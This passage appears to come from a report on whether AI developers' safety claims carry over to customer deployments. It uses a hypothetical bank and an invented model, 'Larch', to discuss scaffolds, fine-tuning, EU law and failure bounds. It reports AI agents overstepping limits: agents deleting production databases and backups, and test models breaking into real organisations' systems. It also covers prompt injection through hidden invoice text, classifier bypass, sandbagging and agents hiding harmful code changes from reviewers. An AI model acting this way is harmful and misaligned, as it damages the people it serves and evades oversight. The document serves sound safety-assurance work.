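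Customers of a commercial fine-tuning service often can't stop training early, because they receive only the finished model. For these services, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that a lower learning rate, which makes each training step change the weights less, removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. The paper covers few closed models, so the result is a reason to try a lower rate, but a customer should still test the model for misalignment.

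That test has to cover more than one setting. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dubiński and colleagues on three methods of preventing emergent misalignment. All three reduced the misalignment, but some of it remained and appeared only in certain contexts, including after harmless prompts. The bank should therefore test its fine-tuned model on ordinary conversation and unrelated tasks as well as on invoices.

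### When better memory looks like a better model

A test can only show what a model does in a particular scaffold, and some scaffolds elicit much more capability than others. Inability claims can therefore depend on the deployment, even though they are supposed to depend on it less than other claims do.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from ARC Prize, an organisation that compares AI with human learning. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% in a standard scaffold, which lets every model keep notes it chooses to write. The same model scored 99.9% in a scaffold with memory features designed by OpenAI, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and summarise the history when it becomes too long.

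The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings. At the highest setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the scaffold without OpenAI's memory features and 98.6% in the scaffold with them, so the settings explain almost none of the gap. With reasoning turned off, it still scored 96.7% with the memory features, higher than its best result without them. The higher scores also cost less to produce.

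OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect in July. The standard scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record when the record became too long, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game repeatedly. With two settings that preserved its reasoning and summarised the record, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

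OpenAI uses these settings in its own products and recommends them to customers, so an ordinary customer may well have a stronger configuration than the people who tested the model. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure anything dangerous, but suppose a developer had tested hacking in the same way, with 80% as the danger level. Results from the standard scaffold would have supported an inability claim, but that claim would have been false for a customer who followed the developer's own advice about memory.

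Mixing up scaffolds can also distort comparisons between models. A widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also printed, gave Astra 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces Astra's figure to the scaffold with OpenAI's memory features and GPT-5.6 Sol's to the standard one. A developer who infers that an older model lacks an ability because a newer one lacks it should check that both ran in the same scaffold.

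### Why a failed capability test proves less than a success

Breaking into a test network once proves that a model can do it, but a failure has several possible explanations. The model may lack the ability, or it may have forgotten an earlier step, lacked a useful tool, received poor instructions or run out of time. Somebody may later remove those obstacles without changing the model. For this reason, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a one-time capability test as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. OpenAI adds safety margins, and it has sometimes treated a model as having reached a dangerous level because it could not rule this out.

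The transfer test should therefore check whether the bank's scaffold makes the model worse when the claim is about fraud, and whether it makes the model better when the claim is that the model cannot break into a network. For the network claim, a 5-point rise in score might not matter if the model is still far below the danger level, while a 1-point rise could matter a great deal if the model was already close to it.

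Which scaffold to test also depends on who can reach the model. If the bank's staff can use the agent only through the bank's scaffold, the test should use that scaffold. A developer who sells access to programmers has to consider the best scaffold that any of them might build. The bank probably can't run a serious hacking test itself, because it lacks the experts, and the developer's safeguards may block the attempts. It could ask the developer to test the bank's scaffold, or to say what range of scaffolds earlier tests covered.

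### Keeping, retesting or dropping a claim

The bank can now make a decision about each claim it hopes to inherit.

A claim needs no new test in a new deployment if nothing it depends on has changed, or if every change can only make the harm in question less likely. For instance, taking away an agent's web access will not make it better at breaking into networks.

The bank should retest the claim if a change could plausibly affect it. The claim then carries over if the whole confidence interval lies within the margin the bank chose beforehand for its own model and the behaviour being tested. If the interval lies partly outside the margin, the bank can collect more data, but it can't use the claim in the meantime. An inability claim carries over if the model still falls well short with the strongest scaffold anyone could use in that deployment.

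The claim should be dropped if the result is clearly outside the margin, if nobody can run the necessary test, or if the deployment lacks what the claim was about, such as a classifier on the developer's servers.

A new model version needs new evidence even if nothing else in the deployment changes. In a test that OpenAI based on its agents' attack on Hugging Face, GPT-5.6 Sol, run without the usual safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time. OpenAI reports 0% for GPT-6 Astra. A customer who switched from either model to the other and kept the old figure would be badly wrong about the new model.

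For the bank, the decisions might look like this:

| What the bank changes | "The model cannot break into a network" | "The model flags 95% of fraudulent invoices" |
|---|---|---|
| It removes a web search tool. | Keep. | Retest if the agent used the tool to look up suppliers. |
| It splits each invoice between several calls. | Retest, unless the developer tested similar scaffolds. | Retest, and check what reaches each call. |
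| It gives the agent a better memory. | Retest; the change may reveal abilities that earlier tests missed. | Retest. |
| It adds strong warnings about fraud. | Keep if the developer's margin is wide. | Retest, and include honest invoices. |
| It fine-tunes the model on old invoices. | Retest. | Retest, along with unrelated behaviour. |
| It runs a compressed copy of the weights. | Keep if the margin is wide, since compression is unlikely to add an ability. | Retest. |
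| It switches to another model version. | Drop until there is evidence for the new version. | Drop until there is evidence for the new version. |

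## Writing down the conditions a claim depends on

The hypothetical bank can tell which claims to retest only if it knows what each one depends on. Developers often leave these conditions out, sometimes because they haven't noticed them. Google DeepMind's case relied heavily on Google's oversight without describing it in any detail, and nobody compared the limits of Ariane 4's software with Ariane 5's flight path.

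### Finding hidden assumptions

One way to find hidden assumptions is to go through the argument step by step and ask what about the customer's setting could make each step false. Suppose a developer sells the bank an invoice agent and claims that the bank will pay no more than 1 in 1,000 fraudulent invoices. The developer's argument has four steps:

| Step in the argument | What could make it false at the bank |
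|---|---|
| The agent flags 95% of fraudulent invoices, as it did in tests. | The bank receives scans in several languages, while the test invoices were typed in English. |
| An employee checks the other invoices and catches 98% of the frauds among them. | The employee has 400 invoices to check before lunch, or sees only the agent's summaries. |
| Only 2% of the remaining 5%, or 1 in 1,000, get past both. | The frauds that fool the agent are also the ones that fool people. |
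| The bank therefore pays no more than 1 in 1,000. | The agent can also pay through an older system that skips the employee's check. |

The third assumption is the easiest to miss because the step that relies on it looks like plain arithmetic. The developer may have measured the 98% on frauds of every kind, and it may not hold for the frauds that fool the agent. If employees catch only half of those, 2.5% get through, which is 25 times the claimed rate.

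People who write an argument tend to find its assumptions too obvious to mention, so someone else should look for them. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, two reviewers each took one branch of the argument, questioned every step and then criticised each other's work.

The search should concentrate on steps where one thing stands in for another, as when a test stands in for real use. Barrett and colleagues looked for "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are not literally true but close enough to be useful. A physicist who ignores air resistance when dropping a cannonball relies on one. The team tested four candidates from DeepMind's argument, including the idea that an AI system's stealth is equivalent to a person's. None was good enough; three lacked evidence, and the team had already replaced the fourth.

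Barrett and colleagues also suggest borrowing a method from industrial safety called a hazard and operability study, in which engineers apply a fixed list of words to each part of a system. For example, applying "no", "late" and "other than" to the assumption "an employee checks each invoice" means asking what happens if nobody checks it, if the check comes after the payment, or if someone other than a trained employee does it.

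### Turning an assumption into a usable condition

A developer who noticed that the argument depends on employees might tell the bank to "use the agent with appropriate oversight". This condition is so vague that neither the bank nor the developer could show whether the bank had met it. DeepMind's phrase "default oversight" was also too vague. The outside reviewers could not tell who would review the model's work, who could approve it, how quickly someone could step in, where that person would take a problem or how they would shut the model down.

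A usable condition can be tested and has an owner, evidence the owner must provide, a way to notice if the condition stops being true, and an expiry date. The railway standard's requirement to link each condition to a hazard is also worth keeping. Here the hazard is that the bank pays a criminal.

| Part | "Use with appropriate oversight", rewritten |
|---|---|
| What must be true | Before any money leaves the bank, an accounts employee opens the original invoice and approves the payment. These employees catch at least 98% of the frauds that the agent misses. |
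| Owner | The head of accounts, who can suspend the agent without asking anyone else |
| Evidence | A test with frauds planted among ordinary invoices on a normal working day, and a check that the agent has no other way to pay |
| How the bank would notice a failure | The payment software blocks and reports any payment without an approval. The head of accounts gets an alert if an employee approves more than 60 invoices in an hour or misses a planted fraud. |
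| Expiry | After six months, or immediately if the model version, the scaffold or the agent's permissions change |

The numbers are invented, and a real developer would have to justify them. Strict numbers also require a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that its employees catch at least 98% of the frauds that the agent misses, the bank would need them to catch 149 out of 149. If the agent misses 1 in 20 frauds, the bank would need about 3,000 test frauds to get 149 that it missed.

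A catch rate of 90% is much easier to show, since catching 29 out of 29 would be enough, but it only supports a claim that the bank pays no more than 1 in 200 fraudulent invoices. The developer could therefore give customers a formula instead of one fixed condition. If employees catch a share *r* of the frauds that the agent misses, the bank pays 5% × (1 − *r*) of fraudulent invoices. A customer with small invoices could accept a lower *r*, and one with large invoices could pay for better checks.

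RobotCorp's plans contain good examples of evidence for conditions about people. To find out whether the agent can sway its reviewers, the company would compare reviewers who see the agent's explanation of its code with reviewers who don't. Testers would also split a harmful change into two to five innocent-looking submissions and see whether anyone noticed. To test the shutdown procedure, the company would set off a real alarm and time how long it took to suspend the agent and withdraw its code.

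It helps if software enforces the condition. RobotCorp's case assumed that the agent had no access to the safety case or the review process. At that stage, only a company policy prevented access, so the team recorded the concern that someone might break the policy unnoticed. A permission setting that blocks access would remove most of that concern, provided somebody checks the setting.

The owner of a condition is sometimes the developer rather than the customer. The bank's fraud figures hold for one version of the model, but Lee and colleagues note that the company supplying a model may update it outside the system owner's control, sometimes without notice. Only the developer can promise to keep the old version available or to announce a change. The bank can record which version answers each request, so that it notices if the developer breaks that promise.

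An expiry date matters because developers are constantly trying to make their models more capable. DeepMind's safety case relied on its model lacking situational awareness, but the case's reviewers point out that this ability makes a product more useful, so the company was working to improve it. The reviewers recommend that developers explain what observed behaviour would invalidate the case.

### What developers should supply

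After their trial, Barrett and colleagues recommended that developers supply three kinds of information with a model, as makers of safety-critical components do in other markets.

The developer would write conditions of use that state what each claim assumes and what the customer has to do to make those assumptions true.

**Failures and vulnerabilities at the model's boundary.** The developer would describe how the model's outputs can go wrong, how attackers can exploit its inputs, and how reliable it is. For example, a criminal might hide text in a scanned invoice telling the agent to approve it. If the developer reports that this sometimes works, the bank can plan a check for it. Otherwise the bank has to discover the trick itself, perhaps after losing money. Failure rates depend on the inputs, so the developer would also have to describe the inputs it used to measure them.

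Customers need capability results for an identified configuration to decide how strong their controls must be. RobotCorp's team designed its code checks to withstand an imagined adversary that writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer, has read the whole codebase and knows exactly how the review process works. The team had no test results to show whether this description was realistic. If the real agent is more capable, the checks may be too weak, and if it is much less capable, the company may be paying for checks it doesn't need.

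The outside review of DeepMind's case adds that developers should identify the weakest parts of their argument and the evidence that would overturn it. It also says they should give reviewers enough detail to judge their tests, including the instructions, scaffold, tools and monitors they used, and explain whether they tried to detect a model that was deliberately underperforming.

These recommendations come from one review and one trial with an imaginary company, so nobody has yet shown that customers could build a sound safety case from such a package. The precedents from railways and cars are encouraging, but railway and car components are much easier to specify than an AI model. A developer could also use conditions to avoid fixing its own faults, as in the railway interlocking example. One safeguard would be to require the developer to show that an ordinary customer can meet each condition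 at a reasonable cost.

### What customers get now

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 contains a good deal of this information, but the bank would still need more:

| What the bank needs | What the system card offers | What the bank would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Results for its configuration | Separate results with and without safeguards, and for the programming interface and Anthropic's own app | Results with the bank's instructions, scaffold and tools |
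| Known failures | Examples such as a coding agent that used another employee's access token | An estimate of how often this would happen with the bank's permissions |
| Weaknesses in safeguards | The number of successful attacks and how long some of them took | The extra protection that the bank should add |
| An expiry date | A warning that the Fable 5 results are a "point-in-time snapshot" | Notice of any change to the classifiers that its claims rely on |

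A developer's usage policy may fill some of these gaps, since its rules for customers can forbid risky uses or require a person to approve certain decisions. But the policy doesn't usually explain which safety claim fails if someone breaks a rule, or what evidence would show that a customer is following it.

Developer documentation serves yet another purpose, helping customers get good results. OpenAI's advice about memory settings, described earlier, is an example. A customer who follows such advice needs to know whether the developer used the same settings when it tested for dangerous capabilities.

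Even a clear version number specifies only part of a configuration. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a technical report on the model in DeepMind's safety case, gives key results for versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro "up to version 06-05". The model solved 2 of 5 stealth challenges and 2 of 11 situational awareness challenges. To use those scores, a customer would also need to know what scaffold, instructions and tools the model was tested with.

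Developers may already have some of the missing information. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers a model's most serious risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. Customers would benefit from seeing those conditions, but the bank would need more. The framework deals with severe harm, such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, and an invoice fraud would be far too small to include.

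### What EU law requires developers to pass on

In the European Union, developers have to give some information to companies that build on their general-purpose models. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, sets two requirements for this documentation. It must give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and allow them to meet their own duties under the AI Act. It must also contain at least the items in the European Commission's *Annex XII*:

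- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system that can include it;
- the acceptable use policies and the licence;
- the release date, the methods of distribution and the relevant software versions;
- the architecture and number of parameters;
- the types, formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs;
- the instructions, tools and infrastructure that a company needs to integrate the model, and how the model interacts with outside hardware and software;
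- information about the data used for training, testing and validation.

The list does not include test results, known failures or conditions of use. A developer could give the bank every item on it, including the model's number of parameters, without disclosing how often hidden text in an invoice misleads the model.

The bank might still have a right to more, because Annex XII is only a minimum. The bank could argue that nobody can have "a good understanding" of a model's limitations without knowing its main failures. The developer could reply that Article 53 also protects trade secrets and confidential business information. *Recital 101*, in the Act's explanatory introduction, calls for "proportionate" transparency, which doesn't settle the disagreement.

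Authorities can get more information than customers can. A developer must, on request, give the EU's AI Office and national authorities technical documentation that includes the testing process and evaluation results. The authorities must keep it confidential.

Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from both documentation duties if their weights, architecture and usage information are public, unless the Act classes them as having systemic risk. A bank that builds on a smaller open model may therefore have no right to the Annex XII documentation and have to rely on what the developer chooses to publish.

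### When a customer takes on a provider's duties

Under the Act, a "provider" is a company that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market. A customer can become the provider of a high-risk system, meaning one for a use that the Act classes as especially sensitive. According to the wording in activemind.legal's *Article 25*, this happens if the customer puts its own name or trademark on such a system, or substantially modifies it and it remains high-risk. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.25* summarises a further case, in which the customer makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose.

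Suppose the bank buys a finished invoice agent and later uses it to decide which people get loans. The Act generally treats assessments of people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so the bank would become the provider of a high-risk system even if it hadn't changed the code. The original provider would generally have to cooperate by giving the bank information and technical access. The new use would also invalidate many inherited claims, because a test of how well an agent spots fraudulent invoices provides little evidence about whether it treats loan applicants fairly.

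A company that changes the model itself may also become the legal provider of the modified model. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's account of the rules and the Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the changes are substantial. Otherwise the company is only the provider of the system it builds. Fine-tuning a large model on 10,000 old invoices would probably not count as substantial, but the bank should check the guidelines before relying on this.

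A change too small to create legal duties may still invalidate a safety claim. In the experiment described earlier, training a model on only 100 harmless examples made it much easier to attack. The bank therefore can't use the legal test to decide whether to retest its model.

The high-risk rules, which include Article 25, do not apply yet. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that lawmakers postponed them to fixed dates instead of waiting until standards and guidance were ready. In June 2026, the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities between suppliers and customers. The position in October 2026 is as follows:

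| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| To give the Annex XII documentation to companies that build on a model | The model's developer, unless the open-source exemption applies | Since 2 August 2025 |
| To meet a model provider's duties after a substantial change to the model | The company that made the change | Now, because the duties of model providers are already in force |
| To meet a high-risk provider's duties after rebranding, substantially modifying or repurposing a system | The company that made the change | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
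| To cooperate with a company that takes over a provider's role | The original provider | From the same dates |

The start date in the first row comes from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 53*. Article 25 also has a paragraph on third parties that supply tools, services or components for high-risk systems. But CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) warns that real supply chains are often more complex than the roles in the Act. For example, a model may reach the bank through a cloud company and a software vendor, and each may assume another company has passed on the conditions. The bank can reduce this risk by writing the conditions it needs into its contracts.

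### Evidence that is too sensitive to share

Some of the evidence for a safety claim could help attackers. A developer that has to keep this evidence secret can often still share the full condition of use that it supports. Suppose the developer knows that a certain phrase gets a hacking request past its classifier in 1 of 50 attempts. The bank needs to know the success rate, what an attacker could do with a successful attempt, and which extra protections would help, but it doesn't need to know the phrase.

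Occasionally a written condition reveals a weakness to attackers. If the developer tells customers not to let the agent open compressed files, an attacker may guess that the classifier can't read them. A list of permitted file types would protect customers just as well without singling out compressed files.

#### Redacted safety cases

The developer can publish its argument without the sensitive parts. The reviewers of DeepMind's case accept leaving out material such as the design of monitors, security settings and the layout of internal systems. They ask developers to state that the hidden evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers.

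Redaction takes little effort and lets anyone check the logic, but customers cannot judge the hidden evidence. DeepMind's case shows why this can matter. If the company had reported only that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on eleven tests of situational awareness, readers might have thought the evidence was strong. DeepMind had published the tests, so the reviewers could see that nine of them were variations on one task.

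#### Third-party attestation

An outside organisation could examine the full evidence and publish its conclusion. OpenAI already uses this approach for information security, through SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification of its controls. Lee and colleagues similarly propose that government bodies or accredited companies check whether a safety case is complete and its evidence authentic, and that a shared registry store the cases that pass.

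Security auditors, however, work to established criteria, while there is no comparable agreement on how much testing is enough to show that a model cannot carry out a cyberattack. A certificate with only the word "passed" would be nearly useless to the bank, which would need to know which configuration the assessors examined, what conditions they attached, which doubts remained and when their conclusion expires. The bank should also ask who paid the assessors, since those who depend on a developer for repeat business have a reason to be lenient.

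#### Restricted access

Selected reviewers can get access to the confidential material or the system itself. They might run their own tests, read records of the model's behaviour or watch how the monitors respond to an attack. Such access gives them the best chance of finding mistakes. The DeepMind reviewers think access should increase with the seriousness of the decision.

This kind of review is also slow. The review of DeepMind's case took months even without that access, and few banks employ people who could do the work. A hundred customers could share the cost of one review team, which would report to all of them under a confidentiality agreement. The team could publish its conclusions and privately give customers a list of weaknesses that affect their deployments.

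The choice should depend on what the customer can test and how much harm a false claim could do. The bank can measure fraud detection on its own invoices, so a redacted account of the developer's tests is enough. It cannot safely test whether the model could break into a network, and a mistake there could do serious harm. For that claim, the bank should ask for a restricted review by reviewers the developer did not choose on its own, with the conditions of use disclosed in full.

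## Showing that the conditions hold in four kinds of deployment

A written condition of use helps a customer only if someone then shows that the customer's deployment meets it. How much work this takes depends on the deployment. Take an invented model called Larch, which people use in four ways:

- An open API lets anyone with a payment card send requests to Larch from their own software.
- A consumer chat product, which Larch's developer runs itself, answers 10 million requests a day.
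- A furniture retailer's support assistant answers 1,000 requests a day. It runs on a copy of Larch that the retailer has fine-tuned on old conversations with customers.
- A payroll company's coding agent can change *production* software, the live software that the company's clients are using. It carries out 50 tasks a day, and each takes about 200 steps.

The developer offers the same three claims to all of them. These claims roughly follow Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, which summarises a real model's "risk, safety, and behavioral profile", but all the numbers for Larch are invented.

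| Claim | Evidence | Conditions of use |
|---|---|---|
| Capability limit: Larch cannot break into a well-defended company network by itself. | Experts tested Larch without safeguards, in the strongest scaffolds they could build. | The weights are unmodified, and the scaffold is no stronger than the tested ones. |
| Safeguard failure rate: Larch and its classifier together give a prohibited answer to no more than about 1 in 10,000 requests. | The developer found no failures in 30,000 requests drawn at random from the chat product. | The weights are unmodified, every request passes through the same classifier, and the requests resemble those in the test. |
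| Behavioural tendency: Larch keeps to the limits in its instructions. | Larch broke a limit in 12 of 4,000 simulated office tasks, each about 20 steps long. | The weights are unmodified, the instructions state the limits, and the tasks resemble those in the test. |

A prohibited answer is one that gives real help with serious harm, for example by supplying malicious code. When Larch works as an agent, a prohibited answer can also be a command that damages a computer system.

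### Turning clean tests into expected failures

The developer saw no failures in 30,000 tests, but the failure rate may still be above zero. If Larch failed on 1 in 10,000 requests, the chance that it would pass all 30,000 independent tests would be 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. With any higher failure rate, that chance would be smaller. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1 in 10,000. For other numbers of tests without a failure, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same bound as the full calculation.

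What this bound allows depends on how much people use the model:

| Deployment | Amount of use | Most failures the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| Support assistant | 1,000 requests a day | 0.1 a day, or one every ten days |
| Chat product | 10 million requests a day | 1,000 a day |
| Coding agent | 200 steps per task, 50 tasks a day | About 2% of tasks, or one task a day |

The true numbers could be much lower, but 30,000 tests are too few to show that. To show that the chat product has no more than one failure a day, the developer would need about 30 million tests without a failure.

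In the agent's figure, each step counts as one request. If the steps are independent, the chance that a task contains no failure is 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 98%, so about 2% of tasks will contain at least one. If failures tend to occur together in a few difficult tasks, fewer tasks will contain one. The share could exceed 2% if the failure rate is higher late in a long task. Even if it isn't, the company would need 600,000 tests without a failure to show that no more than 1 task in 1,000 contains one.

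### Why the tests have to resemble real use

The bound applies only to requests like those the developer sampled, which all came from the chat product, but the table above assumes that it applies to all three deployments.

Most people who use a chat product don't want anything harmful. If 1 request in 1,000 is an attempt to get a prohibited answer, the 30,000 tests contained only about 30 such attempts, and the rest didn't test the safeguards. Thirty attempts without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10% per attempt.

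This doesn't affect the chat product, where attempts are as rare as they were in the test. But if 1 in 100 requests to the API is an attempt, the upper bound for the API is about 1 failure in 1,000 requests, ten times the published figure. At a million requests a day, the API could have almost 1,000 failures a day, while a customer who relied on the published figure would expect no more than 100.

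The developer could get a much tighter bound from 30,000 tests by using attempts instead of ordinary requests. If none succeeded, the bound would be 1 failure in 10,000 attempts. The chat product receives about 10,000 attempts a day, so the bound on its failures would fall from 1,000 a day to one.

These attempts would have to be as varied and skilful as real ones. If the developer wrote 300 harmful requests and reworded each 100 times, the safeguards would probably handle most versions of a request the same way. The result would be closer to 300 independent tests than to 30,000, and the bound would be closer to 1 in 100. Attackers learn from their failures, and one who finds a prompt that works can use it a thousand times and post it online. The developer therefore also needs to know how long skilled attackers take to find such a prompt.

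Tests of single requests also miss harm that builds up over a conversation. Bisconti and colleagues simulated an office in which ordinary file edits led up to a dangerous request. Nine models made the unsafe change in 44.4% of cases on average, ranging from about a fifth for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 92.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Larch's 30,000 tests contained no such sequences, so they provide no evidence about how Larch would handle them.

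### Which claims stand, and who has to show it

| Deployment | Capability limit | Safeguard failure rate | Behavioural tendency | New hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open API | Stands if the developer has tested scaffolds as strong as any customer could build | Does not carry over; retest with requests from the API. | Each customer has to test it in its own software. | Stolen access keys; customers who conceal who their users are |
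| Chat product | Stands | Stands, but allows up to 1,000 failures a day | Stands until the product gets tools that the tests did not include | One user seeing another's conversation; people in distress acting on bad advice |
| Support assistant | Retest, or show that the assistant has no means of attacking a network. | Void until someone tests the fine-tuned model | Void until someone tests the fine-tuned model | Invented refund rules; private details from old conversations |
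| Coding agent | Retest in the company's scaffold; the claim is of little use here. | Does not carry over; retest on long coding tasks. | Retest on long coding tasks. | Deleted records; wrong salaries; malicious instructions hidden in files |

Even a claim that stands has conditions that somebody must discharge. These are the main ones:

| Condition | Where it matters | Who has to show it | Evidence |
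|---|---|---|---|
| Every request passes through the tested classifier. | All four deployments | The developer | Each day, the developer sends known prohibited requests by every route, and the classifier blocks them all. |
| No customer has a stronger scaffold than the tested ones. | Open API | The developer | Capability tests with the best scaffolds that outsiders have published |
| Real requests resemble those in the test. | API, chat product and support assistant | Whoever can read the requests | A comparison between the test set and a random sample of real requests |
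| Fine-tuning has not made the model less safe. | Support assistant | The retailer, with help from the developer | New tests of the fine-tuned weights |
| The agent can reach live systems only through the release process. | Coding agent | The payroll company's infrastructure team | An attempt to connect to them from the agent's workspace before each session |
| An engineer examines every change before release. | Coding agent | The head of engineering | The share of deliberately faulty changes that engineers catch |
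| The company can restore anything the agent damages. | Coding agent | The database team | A timed restoration from backups that the agent cannot reach |

### The API and the chat product

The API's capability limit is hard to establish because it must hold for every customer. A customer who builds a shopping assistant can describe its own scaffold but not other customers' scaffolds, and the people at risk are those whose networks another customer might attack. Only the developer can show that the limit holds, by testing the strongest scaffolds it can find or build and leaving a safety margin.

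The claim about Larch's behavioural tendency is the reverse. Customers write their own instructions, so the developer can't show that those instructions state clear limits and has to pass this condition on to everyone who builds with the API. The developer's own safety case for the API mostly doesn't need the claim, because that case is mainly about misuse. The maker of the shopping assistant needs the claim if the assistant can place orders, and would have to test whether the assistant keeps to a spending limit.

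In the chat product, the developer is also the deployer, so one organisation can check nearly all the conditions. The hard part is deciding whether up to 1,000 failures a day are acceptable. They may be if nearly all of them repeat information easily found in a library. But if one in a hundred gives an attacker something new, that is up to ten a day, which is probably too many. A single failure rate for all prohibited answers doesn't separate these cases, so the developer should measure the most dangerous kinds separately. It could also monitor accounts and suspend people who keep trying to get prohibited answers.

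Some of the chat product's hazards have little to do with any of the three claims. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes Meta employees' concerns that the company's Muse agent might be mixing up conversations from different accounts and exposing private data. Such a fault could come from the software that stores conversations, and then even a perfect test of the model would miss it. For Larch, the team that runs the chat product could create pairs of test accounts, give each account a different secret, and check that neither secret appears in the other account.

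### The fine-tuned support assistant

The measured safeguard failure rate doesn't apply after fine-tuning, because the 30,000 tests were run on different weights. The retailer has no test results for its own copy, and without tests the upper bound on the failure rate is 100%. The assistant started as Larch and may have changed very little, so there is reason to expect good results from a new test, but the retailer can't estimate the failure rate without running it. As described earlier, even training on harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals.

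The classifier is unchanged, so some of the protection remains. But the developer tested Larch and the classifier only together, so it can't tell how many bad answers the classifier would catch alone. If the developer had also published the classifier's own catch rate, the retailer could have started from that figure, although a fine-tuned model may phrase harmful answers in ways the classifier is worse at catching.

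How many new tests the retailer needs depends on how many failures it can accept. With 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, which allows up to one failure a day. To get back to one every ten days, the retailer needs 30,000 clean tests, or about a month of its customers' requests. It could use old requests that were not in the training data and check the assistant's answers without sending them to anyone.

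The retailer also has to recognise failures when they occur. Having people read 30,000 answers closely would be too expensive, so it would probably use another AI model to flag suspicious ones. If that model flags only half of the prohibited answers, a clean result from 30,000 tests provides about as much evidence as one from 15,000 tests with perfect detection, and the bound doubles. The retailer can measure the model's detection rate by adding a few hundred known bad answers and counting how many it flags.

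The developer probably has to help write the harmful requests for the test, because a furniture retailer is unlikely to have a good collection of them. The retailer should supply examples from its own business that the developer would not know to include, such as a caller who pretends to be another customer to learn where a delivery is going.

The retailer may be able to show that the capability limit holds more easily than by retesting. If the assistant can only send replies, look up orders and request refunds, it can't attack a network, whatever it learned from the old conversations. The retailer can check this by listing the assistant's permissions and trying to make it do something outside them. The retailer would then be relying on its own access controls instead of the developer's claim.

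The new hazards are more ordinary. The assistant might promise a refund that the retailer doesn't offer, or repeat a former customer's address from a conversation in the training data. The retailer can remove names and addresses before training, then search the assistant's answers for any it missed. For refunds, it could have the software show the official rules beside each answer and refer any refund above £50 to an employee.

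### The coding agent

The capability limit is the claim that Larch can't break into a well-defended network. This may well be true of the payroll company's agent, but it does little to protect the company, which has already given the agent access to its network. An agent with permission to edit the salary database can do serious damage without any hacking skill.

Bisconti and colleagues collect several reported cases of such damage from 2025 and 2026. In one, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, affecting records for more than 1,200 executives and companies. In another, an agent deleted the production database and backups of the company PocketOS. A payroll company that counts on its backups should therefore check that the agent has no permission to delete them.

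Larch's behavioural tendency is more relevant, but the tests covered tasks of about 20 steps, and Larch broke a limit in 0.3% of those. If the risk grows in proportion to task length, it would be about 3% for a 200-step task, or one or two tasks a day. The risk could also grow faster, for instance if the agent loses track of a limit it read 150 steps earlier. The company has to test the agent on tasks of realistic length.

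It also needs protection that works when the agent breaks a limit. Suppose engineers examine every change before release and catch 95% of the harmful ones. If all the violations were in the code the agent submits, about one every two weeks would get through. Planting faulty changes, much as RobotCorp planned to do, would show whether 95% is realistic. The result may also depend on how people treat each other at work. Habli and colleagues point out that oversight can fail when employees do not feel safe disagreeing with an AI system's decision. A junior engineer who gets blamed for every delay may approve changes she has doubts about.

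However, reviewing code before release does not prevent harm that the agent causes while it is working. If the agent can reach the live database from its workspace, it can delete records at step 40 of a task, long before it submits code for review. The company's argument therefore depends heavily on the condition that the workspace has no connection to live systems except through the release process. The company could easily assume this because the network diagram shows no other connection.

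### Test environments that were not isolated

In 2026, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all relied on an isolation condition that turned out to be false. Each had hired Irregular, a company that tests how well AI models can attack computer systems. In these tests, a model tries to find a piece of hidden information in a fictional company's systems. Developers run the tests without the classifiers that protect released products, to learn the full extent of a model's abilities.

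Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that running tests in this way is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". Nobody had shown that this condition of use held. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the test machines were connected to the internet, and neither company knew. Models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations, mostly while treating those systems as part of the exercise.

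The other developers describe much the same error. In The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta attributes its incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular that gave a model internet access. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that Google confirmed its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems in May. Irregular told Sabin that the cause was the same. OpenAI's account, which the software developer Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, also describes a misconfiguration that gave internet access to tests that were meant to be isolated.

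Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario, in which a fictional company had the same name as a real website. Anthropic, however, describes a different scenario for each of its three incidents. The shared name explains why some models attacked that website, but the lack of isolation seems to have affected more than one scenario.

#### Who was responsible for checking

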